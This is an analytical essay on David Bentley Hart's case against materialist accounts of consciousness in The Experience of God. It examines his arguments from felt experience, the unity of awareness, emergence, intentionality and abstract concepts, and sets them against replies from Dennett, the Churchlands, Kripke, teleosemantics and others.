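# David Bentley Hart's case against materialist accounts of consciousness in The Experience of God

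## The chapter and the picture of matter it attacks

In *The Experience of God* (2013), the American theologian and philosopher David Bentley Hart tries to define "God" as the great theistic religions understand the word, including Judaism, Christianity, Islam, Sikhism and much of Hinduism. Hart comes from an Episcopalian family and converted to Eastern Orthodoxy in his early twenties, though Brown (2025), in *Book review*, thinks "monist" (someone who holds that reality is at bottom one) now fits him better. He defines God as "the one infinite source of all that is", a phrase that the biologist Jerry Coyne quotes from pages 30–31 in a hostile post, *David Bentley Hart on God* (2014). On Hart's account, every object depends on God for its existence, and God is not a very powerful object somewhere in the universe. Hart divides the definition into three parts, being, consciousness and bliss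 (in Sanskrit *sat*, *chit* and *ananda*), and gives each a chapter.

Chapter 4, "Consciousness (Chit)", covers the philosophy of mind in 86 pages (152 to 237). Hart gives the subject this much space in a book about the meaning of "God" because he sees naturalism, the doctrine that nothing exists apart from the physical order, as the only consistent alternative to belief in God. He calls naturalism "an incorrigibly incoherent concept" in the extracts collected in Secretorum's *The Experience of God*, and consciousness is one of his main pieces of evidence against it.

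The page references in Henebury (2015), *An Examination of David Bentley Hart's "The Experience of God" (Part 1)*, allow us to reconstruct the order of Hart's argument. Hart begins with the contrast between mind and matter (154), then insists that consciousness exists only from a first-person point of view (156) and that electrochemical events are not thoughts (159). He deals quickly with the eliminativists, philosophers who deny that mental states as we ordinarily conceive them exist. He then raises the main difficulties he sees for materialism: qualia, the felt qualities of experience; abstract concepts, including number (185–187); reason and language (189); intentionality, the directedness of thought towards something (191–197); and the unity of consciousness. He suggests that materialists reconsider their metaphysics (204), turns to computers (around 219–223), and ends with God as infinite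 consciousness (237).

### Materialism, mechanism and consciousness

Materialism, or physicalism, is the view that everything real, including minds, is physical or wholly fixed by the physical. Hart treats "materialism", "physicalism" and "naturalism" as near synonyms. The philosopher Daniel Dennett, one of Hart's regular opponents, gave a strong version of the view in *Consciousness Explained* (1991). In a passage quoted by The New Atlantis, he says that there is only one sort of stuff, and that the principles that explain radioactivity and photosynthesis can in principle explain every mental phenomenon too.

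Hart explains the mechanical picture of nature by contrasting it with Aristotle's four kinds of cause, in a passage of The Experience of God (2013) that Mars Hill Audio reprints. A bottle has a material cause (the glass), a formal cause (what makes it a bottle, with a bottle's fragility and capacity), an efficient cause (the glass blower) and a final cause (storing wine). Medieval thinkers applied the same scheme to elephants and mountains. The mechanical philosophers of the early modern period stopped treating form and purpose as causes in nature, which left mindless matter and the forces that move it. Hart has little objection to this as a rule of method, but he complains that within a few generations people mistook a useful metaphor for a description of what the world is.

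Readers are most likely to be misled by the term "consciousness," which Hart uses for nearly the whole of mental life. English-speaking philosophers often restrict it to felt experience. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Hard Problem of Consciousness*, for example, defines the "hard problem" as explaining why there is something it is like to be in a given physical state. Hart spells out his broader usage in *Mind, Soul, World* (2016), which he wrote to introduce a colloquium at Notre Dame, but the 2013 chapter already covers just as much of mental life.

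In the 2016 text he rejects as "exorbitantly wrong" the common assumption that, once the hard problem is solved, everything else about the mind will yield to ordinary mechanical or evolutionary explanation. He finds reasoning just as puzzling as felt experience. When someone draws a conclusion, one thought follows another because of what the thoughts mean, whereas one event in the brain follows another because of chemistry and voltage. He finds the same difficulty in abstraction and the unity of awareness, and calls intentionality "perhaps the problem of problems". He also doubts that anyone can separate felt experience from these other features of the mind, since he is not sure a sensation could exist outside a mental act directed at something.

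For Hart, a materialist who explained why red looks the way it does would still have most of the work to do. The breadth of Hart's case also makes it harder to defend, because it has to succeed for reasoning too. Functional explanation, which describes what a state does and how the brain does it, looks much more promising for reasoning than for the look of red.

### The argument from how matter was defined

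The chapter's separate arguments lean on a common line of thought. Hart does not number his premises, but one can put them like this:

1. The founders of modern science described matter by leaving out purpose, meaning and felt quality.
2. Mental life has purpose, meaning and felt quality.
3. Whatever arises from matter alone must follow from the properties matter has.
4. So matter, if it has only the properties in that description, cannot yield mind.

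Hart links the first premise to the conclusion most directly in a passage that Secretorum reproduces. He says that the mechanical philosophy excluded every term peculiar to consciousness, and that its adherents then had no way to fit consciousness back into their inventory of nature. His argument also depends heavily on the third premise, which gets less attention. He uses it on page 154, where he compares living structures to a watch. Nothing in the metal of a watch tends towards telling the time, and he argues that if even complex order is foreign to what matter essentially is, rationality must be more foreign still.

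Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz gave an early version of this argument in the *Monadology*, where he imagined walking through an enlarged brain as one walks through a mill. The visitor would see parts at work but, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports his claim, would nowhere see a conscious thought. Hart adds a historical explanation, which is that the visitor finds no thought because the people who devised the mechanical picture of matter had agreed beforehand to leave thought out of it.

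### Descartes's soul and the machine that makes a mind

If matter is mindless and minds exist, two positions seem to remain. René Descartes took the first in the seventeenth century, arguing that the body is a machine joined to an immaterial soul. The second is that only the machine exists, and its mindless parts somehow produce a mind. In 2016 Hart described the choice as one between a ghost that animates a machine and a machine that generates a ghost, and he thinks both are absurd. The first faces the "interaction problem" of explaining how something immaterial could move something purely material. The numbered argument above applies to the second. Hart complains that materialists often suppose that refuting Descartes's view of the soul establishes their own view, which would follow only if there were no third option.

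Hart is kinder to Descartes than this might suggest. In an aside in the 2013 book, he says that Descartes did not really think of soul and body as a ghost in a machine. In 2016 he goes further and says that Descartes is "not even the villain of the tale", because he was the first to see clearly that matter, understood mechanically, cannot include any part of mental life, even the faintest sensation. Hart thinks Descartes's error was to accept that picture of matter. He explains why the compromise did not last in a passage from *Roland in Moonlight* (copyright 2020), which Church Life Journal reprints as *Plan for a Book on the Science of Mind*. He says that people want a single basis for explanation, and the new sciences covered only the body. Scientists had confined themselves to matter for purposes of method, and in time people took the limits of that method to be the limits of reality.

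Hart (2013) finds a third option in thought from before the seventeenth century. Platonists, Stoics and the Christian philosophers of late antiquity and the Middle Ages, he says, never thought of matter as independent of spirit. They believed that rational causes were at work in matter from the start and that matter was directed towards mind. They saw spirit as the fuller reality and thought matter existed only by sharing in it. They had no interaction problem because they did not begin with two unrelated substances.

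It is unclear how much of this Hart wants to revive. The reviewer for Public Discourse (2014), who writes in the tradition of Aristotle and Thomas Aquinas, admires his criticism of both modern positions but cannot tell what Hart would put in their place. The obvious candidate is hylomorphism, Aristotle's and Aquinas's doctrine that a living thing is a single substance, matter organised by a form, which is its soul. But Hart finds hylomorphism "ultimately inadequate". In 2013 he preferred what he calls a metaphysics of eminence, in which higher realities contain lower ones and express themselves in them. By 2016 he was calling the conclusion he was working towards "theistic idealism".

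The older view avoids the question of how mindless matter produces mind by denying that matter is mindless, but this denial does not explain why damage to one region of the brain destroys speech and damage to another destroys sight. Hart's 2020 account of the four causes strengthens this objection, because he says they were never rival forces and are better understood as "rational relations", the logical structure of a thing. If so, restoring form and purpose changes how we describe a brain without obviously adding to our knowledge of how it works.

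### Does the argument reach present-day physicalism?

Leaving a property out of a method does not show that the thing under study lacks it. A shop's ledger might list the price and quantity of its green scarves but not their colour. Similarly, physicists may describe matter without mentioning felt quality or meaning, and matter arranged as a brain may still have both.

Hart can hardly dispute the principle, because his own main charge against naturalists is that they mistake a rule about what to investigate for a discovery about what exists. But the principle limits what he can conclude from the first premise. The history shows that a certain description of matter leaves out mind, not that matter itself is mindless. Step 4 must therefore remain conditional, and it counts only against people who think the description is complete. Some people do think this, and Dennett came close to it in 1991.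 Even against them, the argument shows only that the description is incomplete, which is a much weaker conclusion than that mind is not physical.

A present-day physicalist also need not believe in seventeenth-century matter. Physics now includes fields, charge and quantum indeterminacy, which a mechanical philosopher would not have recognised as the behaviour of colliding inert lumps. Physicalists also differ over which step to reject. In *Moving Forward on the Problem of Consciousness*, the philosopher David Chalmers distinguishes "type-A" materialists, who think that explaining what mental states do leaves nothing more to explain, from "type-B" materialists, who grant that experience poses a distinct problem but think materialism can accommodate it. A type-A materialist will reject premise 2 as Hart understands it, while a type-B materialist can say that the gap lies between two ways of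 describing one thing, as with the scarves and the ledger.

Hart has a reasonable reply to the point about modern physics. Fields and quantum states are still quantities of the old sort, which any observer can measure from outside, and none of them restores purpose or meaning. He makes this continuity explicit in *All Things Are Full of Gods* (2024), a dialogue among Greek gods whose opening appeared in *The Lamp* as "The Irreducible". Psyche, who argues Hart's side, extends the charge against mechanism to its "descendants", including physicalism, and asks whether they can explain what the original method set aside on principle.

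His more important answer is already in chapter 4. In a passage that Mars Hill Audio reprints, he allows that someone might explain consciousness in physical terms, but says that doing so would demand "a radical revision of those terms". I would take this to be the crux if the word "physical" had a settled meaning. If physicists revised their terms to include something mental, a physicalist could call that a success for physics and Hart could call it the end of physicalism, even if they agreed on all the facts. Philosophers call the underlying problem Hempel's dilemma, after Carl Hempel. If "physical" means what today's physics describes, physicalism is probably false, since today's physics is unfinished. If it means whatever a final physics will describe, physicalism says very little. Hart's argument has force against the first kind of physicalism. Against the second, he needs a reason to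 think a final physics will leave mind out, and the history of the mechanical philosophy does not supply one.

### Impossible in principle, or not yet explained

Hart thinks that the usual kinds of explanation of consciousness answer the wrong question. His case does not rest on the present state of neuroscience or, as The Worthy House's sympathetic review *The Experience of God* (2018) rightly says, on our ignorance about consciousness. In chapter 4, he illustrates the problem with a friend who lives under a large roof that hovers unsupported in the air. You ask how this is possible, and the friend answers that the roof keeps the rain out. The answer is true, and natural selection may well favour people who stay dry, but you still do not know how the roof stays up. Hart thinks that accounts of what consciousness is for, or of the stages by which it evolved, fail in the same way.

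Hart aims the illustration at the philosopher J. J. C. Smart, who suggested that awareness might be a kind of "proprioception", in which one part of the brain monitors the others. This is a little unfair, because the idea of a monitor at least sketches how awareness might work, as well as what it is for. Hart also objects that Smart has put a smaller brain inside the brain to monitor the larger one's perceptions, which starts an infinite regress. The regress follows only if the monitor needs the same awareness it is meant to explain, and a materialist will say that it does not.

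Hart's confidence varies from text to text. In "The Illusionist", a 2017 essay excerpted in Patheos' *David Bentley Hart Critiques Dennett and Descartes*, he writes that no causal narrative joins brain events to experiences, "and probably never can be one". His 2024 dialogue omits the "probably". When Hephaistos, the materialist, warns against predicting what future sciences will achieve, Psyche replies that one can do so when the question is one of logic. She argues that scientific method admits only what an observer can describe in the third person, that experience exists only in the first person, and that no amount of third-person data will turn into first-person experience. She repeats Hart's 2013 concession that a radically revised concept of the physical might change things, but thinks this unlikely.

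Critics answer that Hart argues from personal incredulity, concluding that a brain could not produce experience because he cannot imagine how it could. In a second post, *David Bentley Hart* (2014), Coyne lists "the scientifically inexplicable fact of consciousness" among the old arguments for God that he finds in the book. Hart denies that he argues from incredulity, and the charge is unfair to his argument as a whole, since he gives a reason for the impossibility. The charge fits the third premise better. When he says that the passage from physical causes to a unified, thinking subject would have to be "essentially magical", he is reporting that he can see no intelligible route from one to the other, just as earlier generations could see no route from chemistry to life.

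Hart himself raises a difficulty for his argument, the view of Colin McGinn and the other "new mysterians" that evolution may not have equipped human brains to understand thought. If McGinn is right, nobody will ever explain consciousness physically, but materialism could still be true. Hart replies only that he thinks it "much more likely" that intellectual fashion, as well as biology, imposes the limits. That may be so, but a proof of impossibility would have to rule out McGinn's view, not just judge it less likely. To do that, Hart must defend the third premise directly, by showing that no arrangement of parts could have a property that nothing in the parts would lead us to expect.

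## Felt experience, the unity of awareness and the appeal to emergence

Felt experience is the best support for Hart's claim that mind cannot follow from the properties of matter. Thomas Nagel made the phrase "what it is like" famous in 1974. His example, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consciousness* explains, was the bat. We can find out how a bat steers by echoes without learning what that is like for the bat.

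Hart's example is a red rose. Imagine that neuroscientists have recorded everything that happens in your eyes and brain while you look at one. Their record covers the wavelengths of the light, the cells that fire and the order in which they fire, and anyone with the right training can check it. Someone blind from birth could learn the whole record by heart and still not know how the rose looks to you. One can set out the argument like this:

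1. A complete physical account of seeing the rose contains only what any observer could in principle record.
2. How the rose looks to you is not something another observer could record.
3. So the account leaves out how the rose looks.
4. So how the rose looks is not physical.

In *The Illusionist*, a review of Dennett's *From Bacteria to Bach and Back*, Hart (2017) puts this gap first among the problems that the mind poses for physicalism. The rose returns in the 2024 dialogue, which partly repeats the 2013 arguments almost word for word, according to WORLD's *The mysteries of mind*. In the opening printed by The Lamp, Psyche enters holding a rose she has just picked, and she talks less about its colour than about the desire and deliberation that went into picking it. She says that reducing first-person experience to third-person functions would be like reducing a person's height to their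 charisma. The analogy is weaker than it looks, because height and charisma vary independently, whereas Psyche herself grants that minds and bodies are not found apart in normal experience.

### Identity and illusion

A materialist can accept step 3 and reject step 4. Water is H2O, but people knew water for thousands of years before anyone had heard of hydrogen, and nobody could have discovered the formula by thinking about the word "water". "Water" and "H2O" express two concepts of one substance. "How the rose looks" and "the activity of these cells" may likewise express two concepts of one event.

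Paul Churchland gives this reply in *Matter and Consciousness*, in a passage quoted in an article from the Institute of Noetic Sciences (2020). He says the warmth of summer air is the mean kinetic energy of molecules, even though it does not feel like it. Similarly, our pains and hopes may fail to seem like states of a neural network only because introspection is not precise enough to show us the details. The article objects that this begs the question. That objection would succeed if Churchland were offering a proof, but he says only that this "may be" the reason, and a possibility is enough to block the inference from step 3 to step 4.

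The American philosopher Saul Kripke found a weak point in the comparison in *Naming and Necessity*, his lectures of 1970. Molecular motion would still be heat if no creature felt it, so scientists could identify heat with motion and treat the feeling as an effect on us. Nobody can do the same with pain, because a pain that did not feel like pain would not be one. Hart's case needs something like Kripke's point, which explains why the usual scientific identities are poor models for identifying experience with brain activity. The felt quality that scientists set aside when they explained heat is now what they need to explain.

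Stephen Downes (2017), a Canadian writer on education and technology who answered Hart's review point by point, finds the gap no more amazing than the fact that he is not other people. He imagines his eyes separated from his head so that he can watch his own brain through a microscope while someone prods him with a hot iron. Each prod makes neurons fire, he feels the firing as pain, and he concludes that the firing and the pain are the same thing. But he would see only a perfect correlation, which a dualist would also expect. His remark about other people is still a good one, because if pain is a brain state, reading a description of that state should not hurt. A physicalist should therefore expect step 3 to be true.

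Psyche comes close to conceding the point when she says that an electrical pulse is not a private impression, "or at least, if it is", we have no way to understand "that arcane identity". The identity may hold even if nobody understands it. Hart therefore has a strong case that no one can work out how a rose looks from a description of neurons, but a much weaker case that the look is something more than the neurons.

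Hart reports that Dennett compares experience to the icons on a computer screen, which are simple and useful and hide the machinery beneath them, and that he considers consciousness itself another such "user-illusion". If you insist that you know you have real qualia, Dennett answers "No, you don't", because the only support for your conviction is its vehemence. Hart replies that you cannot be under the illusion that you are conscious, since only conscious minds have illusions. A straight stick may look bent in water, but if it looks any way at all to you, you are having an experience. He thinks Dennett has confused whether our impressions are accurate with whether we have any.

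Hart's objection to Dennett succeeds if an illusion must be something felt, but Dennett's defenders use the word differently. They think that the brain misrepresents its own states as having a special inner quality, and that people then sincerely judge and report that they have it. On this view, a system could misjudge its own workings without feeling anything. To answer them, Hart must deny that anything could make even a false judgement without being conscious. He does, saying that merely having convictions shows you your own "intrinsic intentionality" and private experience. The strength of his reply to Dennett therefore depends on his account of thought.

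Paul and Patricia Churchland, the best-known eliminativists, propose that a mature neuroscience may lead us to drop our everyday mental vocabulary, as chemists dropped phlogiston, the substance that burning things supposedly released. In the passage of chapter 4 that Mars Hill Audio reprints, Hart responds with sarcasm about the "credulous savages" who still believe in "folk psychology". He could have pointed out that the proposal does little to solve the problem of the rose, because the Churchlands aim it mainly at beliefs and desires. They tend to give the identity reply about sensations, treating them as brain states that we know under another description.

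### The regress of unifiers

The review of the 2024 book in Wayfare has a good everyday example of the unity of consciousness. You sip orange juice at an outdoor café, hear a train whistle in the distance and smell wisteria, and all of this is a single experience. Descartes thought that unity of this kind was enough to prove dualism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Unity of Consciousness*, his reason was that he could distinguish no parts in himself as a thinking thing. Hart turns the point into a regress, which he states most fully in 2017:

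1. Many sensations and thoughts are present together to one subject.
2. If the brain produces this unity, some part of the brain must bring them together.
3. Every part of the brain has parts of its own.
4. Anything with parts needs something else to unify it.
5. So the unifying part needs a further unifier, and so on without end.

Hart adds that even if the series ended, whatever was at its end would already need to understand the variety it was organising. He compares turning sense data into perceptions with translation, which requires someone who understands more than the original text.

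The usual materialist reply rejects steps 2 and 4. The taste, the whistle and the scent may form one experience because the processes behind them influence one another and jointly guide what you say, do and remember. Similarly, three strands of a plait hold together because of the way they cross, without needing a fourth strand to hold them. Dennett argued along these lines in 1991, when he attacked the idea of a "Cartesian theatre", a place in the brain where everything comes together for an inner audience.

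Hart names Immanuel Kant as someone who saw that the unity of awareness is a problem for materialism. Kant did think that materialism could not explain the thinking subject, but in the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781) he also denied that the unity of a thought proves the thinker to be simple, meaning without parts. He wrote that, as far as the concepts go, several substances might produce one thought together, much as the motion of a body is the combined motion of its parts. This is nearly the same as the reply about the plait, and it counts against step 4.

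Hart partly anticipates the reply in 2013. He imagines a materialist who dissolves consciousness into tiny elements and then reassembles it, as a pointillist picture dissolves into dots when you come close and returns when you step back. "Who does the standing back, after all?" he asks. The dots make a picture only for a viewer, so the comparison assumes the point of view it was supposed to explain. He makes the same complaint about comparing the mind to a camera, which does not look at its own pictures.

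Hart is right about canvases and cameras, but a plait holds together whether or not anyone is looking at it. If the brain's processes hold together in that way, they need no further unifier and there is no regress. Hart can still ask why such processes should have a point of view at all, but that repeats his question about the rose. His own alternative is no clearer. In 2016 he said that unified awareness seems to come from "an indivisible subjective simplicity", but calling the subject simple does not explain how something without parts could take in the juice, the whistle and the wisteria together and still tell them apart.

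Patients with divided brains create more difficulty for the idea of an indivisible subject. Surgeons have treated severe epilepsy by cutting the corpus callosum, the thick bundle of fibres that joins the two halves of the brain. In experiments that began in the 1960s, Roger Sperry and Michael Gazzaniga flashed words to the left of where such a patient was looking, so that only the right half of the brain received them. Patients would typically say that they had seen nothing, while their left hand picked out the object that the word named. If this means that each patient had two centres of awareness, then the subject can be divided by surgery.

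The evidence is mixed. Yair Pinto and colleagues reported in 2017 that two patients could indicate the location of a stimulus anywhere in their visual field, in speech or with either hand, but could not compare stimuli on opposite sides. They concluded that the operation had split the patients' perception but not their consciousness.

Hart can also accommodate the less favorable interpretation. In a passage of the 2013 book that Secretorum reproduces, he says that "individual psychology is complicated, but subjective consciousness is simple", and in 2016 he denied that by unity he meant mere psychological integrity. On this view, the operation might damage a person's psychology while each stream of awareness remained perfectly unified. But it is very hard to understand how one stream could become two if the subject never had parts, and easy if unity depends on connections between parts of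 the brain.

### Small steps and differences in kind

Hart argues that evolution does not solve these problems, even though it builds complicated things out of simple ones without planning them. He meant the hovering roof, and his complaint against Smart's self-monitoring brain, to show that the usefulness of consciousness does not explain how it is possible. In 2016 he wrote more generally that a structural paradox "cannot be resolved by a genetic narrative" (a story about origins), since such a story can only move the puzzle to an earlier episode.

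In the 2013 book, Hart lists an amoeba, a cephalopod, a reptile, a mammal and an early hominid, and says that at some stage in the series "a qualitative abyss still must be bridged". In the 2017 review, he calls the idea that evolution could bridge it gradually the "pleonastic fallacy" (a pleonasm is the use of more words than necessary), which he defines as the attempt to explain away an absolute difference in quality by adding up many small differences in quantity. He had already applied this reasoning to existence elsewhere in the 2013 book, where he says that no "merely quantitative calculation" of processes, forces or laws can cross the difference between existing and not existing.

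Downes suggests in reply that consciousness increases gradually, with none in rocks, a minimal amount in plants, more in animals and most in us. He compares this to walking from the south of Asia to the north. A walker from India to China must cross a border at some point, but a walker going north never crosses a line where the south stops. The comparison does show that a difference can be large and real without arising at any particular step. But even the faintest experience is an experience, and Downes's scale starts at zero, so he still hasn't answered Hart's question of how any experience arises where there was none.

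The weak point in Hart's argument is the word "absolute". Many apparent differences in kind turn out to allow intermediate cases. In the 2024 dialogue, Hephaistos says this of chemistry and life, denying that one miraculously turned into the other at any point. Hart would have to show that consciousness is unlike life in this respect. The charge of fallacy cannot show this, because it rests on the assumption that the difference is absolute. Someone who thinks that the look of the rose is a brain state has no reason to accept that assumption.

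### Weak and strong emergence

Materialists often say that consciousness "emerges" from the brain. Philosophers use the word in two different senses. A property is weakly emergent if the parts lack it but someone who knew everything about the parts and how they interact could in principle work it out. For example, water is liquid at room temperature although hydrogen and oxygen are gases, and chemists can explain this by how the atoms bond and the molecules attract one another. A property is strongly emergent if even complete knowledge of the parts and their interactions would not be enough to work it out, so that an extra law of nature is needed to link the property to that arrangement of matter. The English philosopher C. D. Broad defended a form of strong emergence in 1925.

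Hart accepts weak emergence in general and rejects strong emergence, though he does not use these terms in his 2016 discussion. He agrees that wholes commonly have properties "different in kind" from those of their parts, but insists that these differences must be reducible to the properties of the parts. Otherwise, he says, an appeal to emergence would be hard to tell from an appeal to magic. According to Wayfare, the 2024 book argues that we can see how hydrogen and oxygen yield water, but not how parts without meaning or intentionality could yield something that has both.

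"Magic" is too strong a word, although the biologist T. H. Huxley made a similar comparison in 1866, when he wrote that the appearance of consciousness in irritated nervous tissue was as unaccountable as the appearance of the djinn when Aladdin rubbed his lamp (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Explanation has to stop somewhere, and physicists already accept basic laws that they cannot derive from anything deeper. A law linking brain states to experiences would be another of these. Such a law would not help a materialist much, however, because physical facts and physical laws would no longer determine everything by themselves. Hart's objection therefore works against materialists who rely on strong emergence. Against those who think that consciousness is weakly emergent and that nobody has yet seen how, he has to rely on his example of the rose instead.

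A wave is an example of weak emergence, which Hart allows, so it is not a counterexample to his argument. It is a different sort of thing from a molecule. As it crosses a pond, it travels sideways while the water mostly moves up and down, and similar mathematics describes waves in quite different materials. But anyone who knows how the bits of water push and pull on their neighbours can derive the wave. The example may also suggest that a mind depends on a pattern and could survive a change of material. However, the derivation starts and ends with motion, so it gives no hint of how a pattern could feel like anything.

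Downes prefers to compare consciousness with fire. When wood burns, the chemical reaction produces gases and char, and the flame is glowing soot. Someone who understands this and still asks where the fire is has made a mistake, because there is no fire over and above the burning. In the same way, he says, there is no consciousness over and above the stimulation of layers of neurons.

This is a claim of identity more than of emergence, and it has the weakness that Kripke found in the comparison with heat. Chemists can explain the light and heat that a fire gives off, but how the flame looks and how the warmth feels depend on the person sitting beside it, whom the chemistry of wood does not cover. The analogy clarifies Downes's view that consciousness is nothing extra, but gives Hart no reason to accept it.

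### What experiments on the brain can show

In a 2025 *Nature* paper, the Cogitate Consortium tested two leading scientific theories of consciousness, whose supporters had agreed on predictions in advance. According to global neuronal workspace theory, information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it widely, and the prefrontal cortex is central to this process. Integrated information theory identifies consciousness with the way a system's parts form a single causal whole, and its supporters look for this mainly at the back of the cortex.

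The team used scanners and, in some epilepsy patients, electrodes inside the skull to measure brain activity in 256 people as they looked at images such as faces and letters. Some of each theory's predictions were correct. But the researchers did not find the lasting synchronisation at the back of the cortex that integrated information theorists had predicted or, for the most part, the burst of prefrontal activity that workspace theorists expected when an image disappeared.

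A clear victory for either side would not have changed Hart's mind. He wrote in 2016 that materialist theories generally end in correlations between brain events and mental acts, and that theories of integrated "information" confuse subjective awareness with objective data. In his 2024 dialogue, Psyche says that even a complete catalogue of such correlations would only restate the mystery. This seems fair to say of the Cogitate study, which varied what people saw and recorded what their brains did. No result could have explained why broadcasting or integrating information should feel like anything.

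But Psyche goes further, saying that we have no better reason to call the mind something the brain does than to call the brain an instrument the mind uses. She overlooks experiments in which someone acts on the brain directly. Surgeons can make a patient see flashes of light by applying a small current to the visual cortex, and an anaesthetist can take away experience altogether by changing the brain's chemistry. We normally tell a cause from a mere correlate by changing one thing and seeing whether another changes. And if the brain were only the mind's instrument, one might expect a patient under anaesthetic to be awake but unable to act, like a pianist whose piano is locked.

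## Thought about things, abstract concepts and reasoning

Hart replies to Dennett that anyone who has convictions must be conscious, which assumes that a mindless thing could not have them. A conviction is always about something, and Hart thinks nothing purely physical is about anything. Intentionality, the property of being about something, covers much more than doing things intentionally. Remembering your grandmother and doubting a rumour are both intentional in this sense.

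Franz Brentano revived the term from medieval philosophy in 1874 and proposed that intentionality separates the mental from the physical. He noticed that a thought can have an object that does not exist. In 1859, for example, the French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier suggested that an unseen planet was disturbing Mercury's orbit. Astronomers spent decades looking for this planet, which they called Vulcan, and were thinking about it even though it did not exist. A physical relation, such as kicking a ball, requires an object that exists.

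Thought also picks things out under a description. The morning star and the evening star are both the planet Venus, but someone who does not know this may believe that the evening star is a planet and deny that the morning star is. The planet is the same, so the difference must lie in how the person thinks of it. In 2016 Hart called thought "aspectual" for this reason and contrasted it with the "limitless ocean of causal sequences" that reaches our senses.

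### From aboutness to purpose

Hart's argument, which he put most clearly in 2016, goes roughly like this:

1. Every thought is directed at some end, under some particular meaning.
2. Physical causes, as materialists describe them, have no ends or meanings.
3. A process that consists only of such causes cannot have an end or a meaning either.
4. So thought is not such a process.

In the first premise, Hart deliberately treats being about something and having a purpose as the same thing. He says that intentionality is "nothing but teleology", or purposiveness. But a memory of yesterday's lunch is about the lunch without obviously aiming at anything. In a passage from chapter 5 of the 2013 book, which Secretorum reproduces, he argues that you could not even make sense of a glass of water unless your mind were already seeking something in or beyond it. This may explain why you notice the glass,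 but not what makes your thought about the glass rather than the table.

From the second and third premises, Hart concludes that intentionality could not have evolved as the eye did. In the chapter 4 passage that Mars Hill Audio reprints, he accepts that a light-sensitive patch of skin could be the first step towards an eye. Even a slight sensitivity to light is useful, and natural selection can improve on it. But he says no "meaning-sensitive" patch could have started intentionality, because meanings exist only where minds already think and are not physical things that a nerve could respond to.

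Downes agrees with Hart that intentionality is the real problem of consciousness. He proposes that thoughts about objects are themselves sensations, which arise as layers of neurons organise themselves. But unlike a sensation of warmth, the thought that Paris is the capital of France is either true or false. A materialist therefore needs to explain how a physical state could be wrong.

### The frog and the pellet

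Teleosemantics, the strongest naturalist theory of intentionality, was designed to explain this. According to the theory, a mental state means whatever natural selection or learning shaped it to track. Ruth Millikan and Fred Dretske developed it in the 1980s, and Karen Neander defended a detailed version in *A Mark of the Mental* (2017). They begin with biological functions. A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise, but only the pumping helps explain why animals with hearts survived to pass them on. Pumping is therefore the heart's function, whether or not anyone intended it, and a diseased heart that pumps badly still has that function.

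The standard example is a frog. Some cells in its visual system fire when something small and dark moves past, which makes the frog flick out its tongue. In a pond, that thing is often a fly. But if an experimenter throws a lead pellet past the frog, the same cells fire and the frog snaps at the pellet.

If a state means whatever causes it, then a frog's nerve cells that fire at a pellet just as they would at a fly mean "fly or pellet", and the frog can never be wrong. Teleosemantics avoids this result by defining meaning by evolutionary history. Frogs have these cells because the cells helped their ancestors catch flies, and catching pellets never helped a frog. On this view, the firing means that a fly is present, so a frog whose cells fire at a pellet has made a mistake.

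The frog's state can thus be about a fly when there is no fly. Thoughts about Vulcan are harder to explain, since nobody's ancestors ever tracked it. A teleosemanticist would have to treat them as combinations of simpler thoughts, such as "planet" and "closer to the Sun than Mercury".

Supporters of the theory disagree about what the frog's state means. The flies in the pond were also food and small, dark, moving things, so a frog that caught one caught all three. Millikan says the state means "food", because the tongue-flick does its job only if it catches food. Neander says it means "something small, dark and moving", because that is what the visual cells can detect. If Neander is right, the frog sees the pellet correctly, and its cells go wrong only if, say, brain damage makes them fire at something large. Jerry Fodor objected that natural selection cannot settle the question, because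 frogs will leave the same number of descendants whether they catch flies or catch small dark things that happen to be flies.

Fodor's objection resembles Hart's point about the morning star. Natural selection determines which things a state tracks much better than it determines the description under which the state presents them. For human beings, a materialist can add that concepts differ in their connections to other concepts. Someone may have two ways of keeping track of Venus, one connected to dawn and the other to dusk, without realizing that both track the same planet. This is a reasonable sketch of how two different thoughts can be about one planet, though it does not apply easily to a frog.

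It is also unclear whether selection supplies real purposes. Hart can say that frogs with certain cells survived and others did not, and that nothing in this process had a purpose. John Searle distinguished the intrinsic intentionality of minds from the "as-if" intentionality we attribute to a lawn when we call it thirsty. On his view, the frog's cells may be about flies only in this as-if sense. Conciliar Post's *A Defense of Nagel, Part IV* (2015) draws on Searle's classification when it discusses intentionality as one of Hart's six features of mind.

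This reply is awkward for Hart, who says in the 2020 book plan published by Church Life Journal that only "metaphysical prejudice" makes people regard biologists' talk of purposes as a dispensable fiction. If those purposes are real, premise 2 is false of living things, and Hart must argue that their existence itself refutes materialism. Millikan would disagree, because she thinks a function consists entirely in a history of ordinary causes.

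But if functions depend on history, then on this theory thoughts do too. Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and by chance assembling an exact physical copy of him. The copy would talk as he did, but it would have no evolutionary past and would never have learned anything, so on a strict version of the theory it would have no thoughts. Millikan accepts this, but many philosophers think the example shows that she has explained the wrong thing.

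Hart's claim about the patch is weaker than his claim about descriptions. Evolution needed to begin only with a state that had the job of tracking something, not with an organ that detected meanings. A patch that steers a worm towards shade may already be such a state. Hart would have to show that no amount of elaboration could turn this kind of tracking into thought.

### Number and other abstractions

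Hart is more confident about abstract concepts. In a passage from the 2013 book that Coyne quotes in a third post, *David Bentley Hart tells us that God is bliss and consciousness* (2014), Hart says he does not believe that physicalism can account for intentionality, and "still less" for our ability to understand reality through abstract concepts. One of his examples is number (pages 185 to 187). The number seven has no weight or location, and no light from it can reach our eyes, but we know that it is prime. Hart thinks nature could hardly have given us our most general abstractions because, as he writes in chapter 5, "abstract concepts are not natural objects".

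This argument confuses a concept with what it is a concept of. Seven may exist outside space and time, but a child's concept of seven could still be a capacity of the child's brain. In 1973, Paul Benacerraf asked how anyone could know about an object that has no effects. The question is just as hard for someone who believes in immaterial minds, since seven has no effect on a soul either. Hart can answer that finite minds share in a divine mind that contains such truths, but he cannot use that answer as a premise in an argument against naturalists.

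Naturalists often say that we learn abstract concepts. Two-year-olds can often recite number words without understanding them. When the psychologist Karen Wynn asked young children for particular numbers of toys, some gave one toy for "one" and a handful for every other number. Over the following months, such children learn "two" and then "three". Eventually they grasp that the last word in a count gives the number of things counted, and can then use the larger numbers too.

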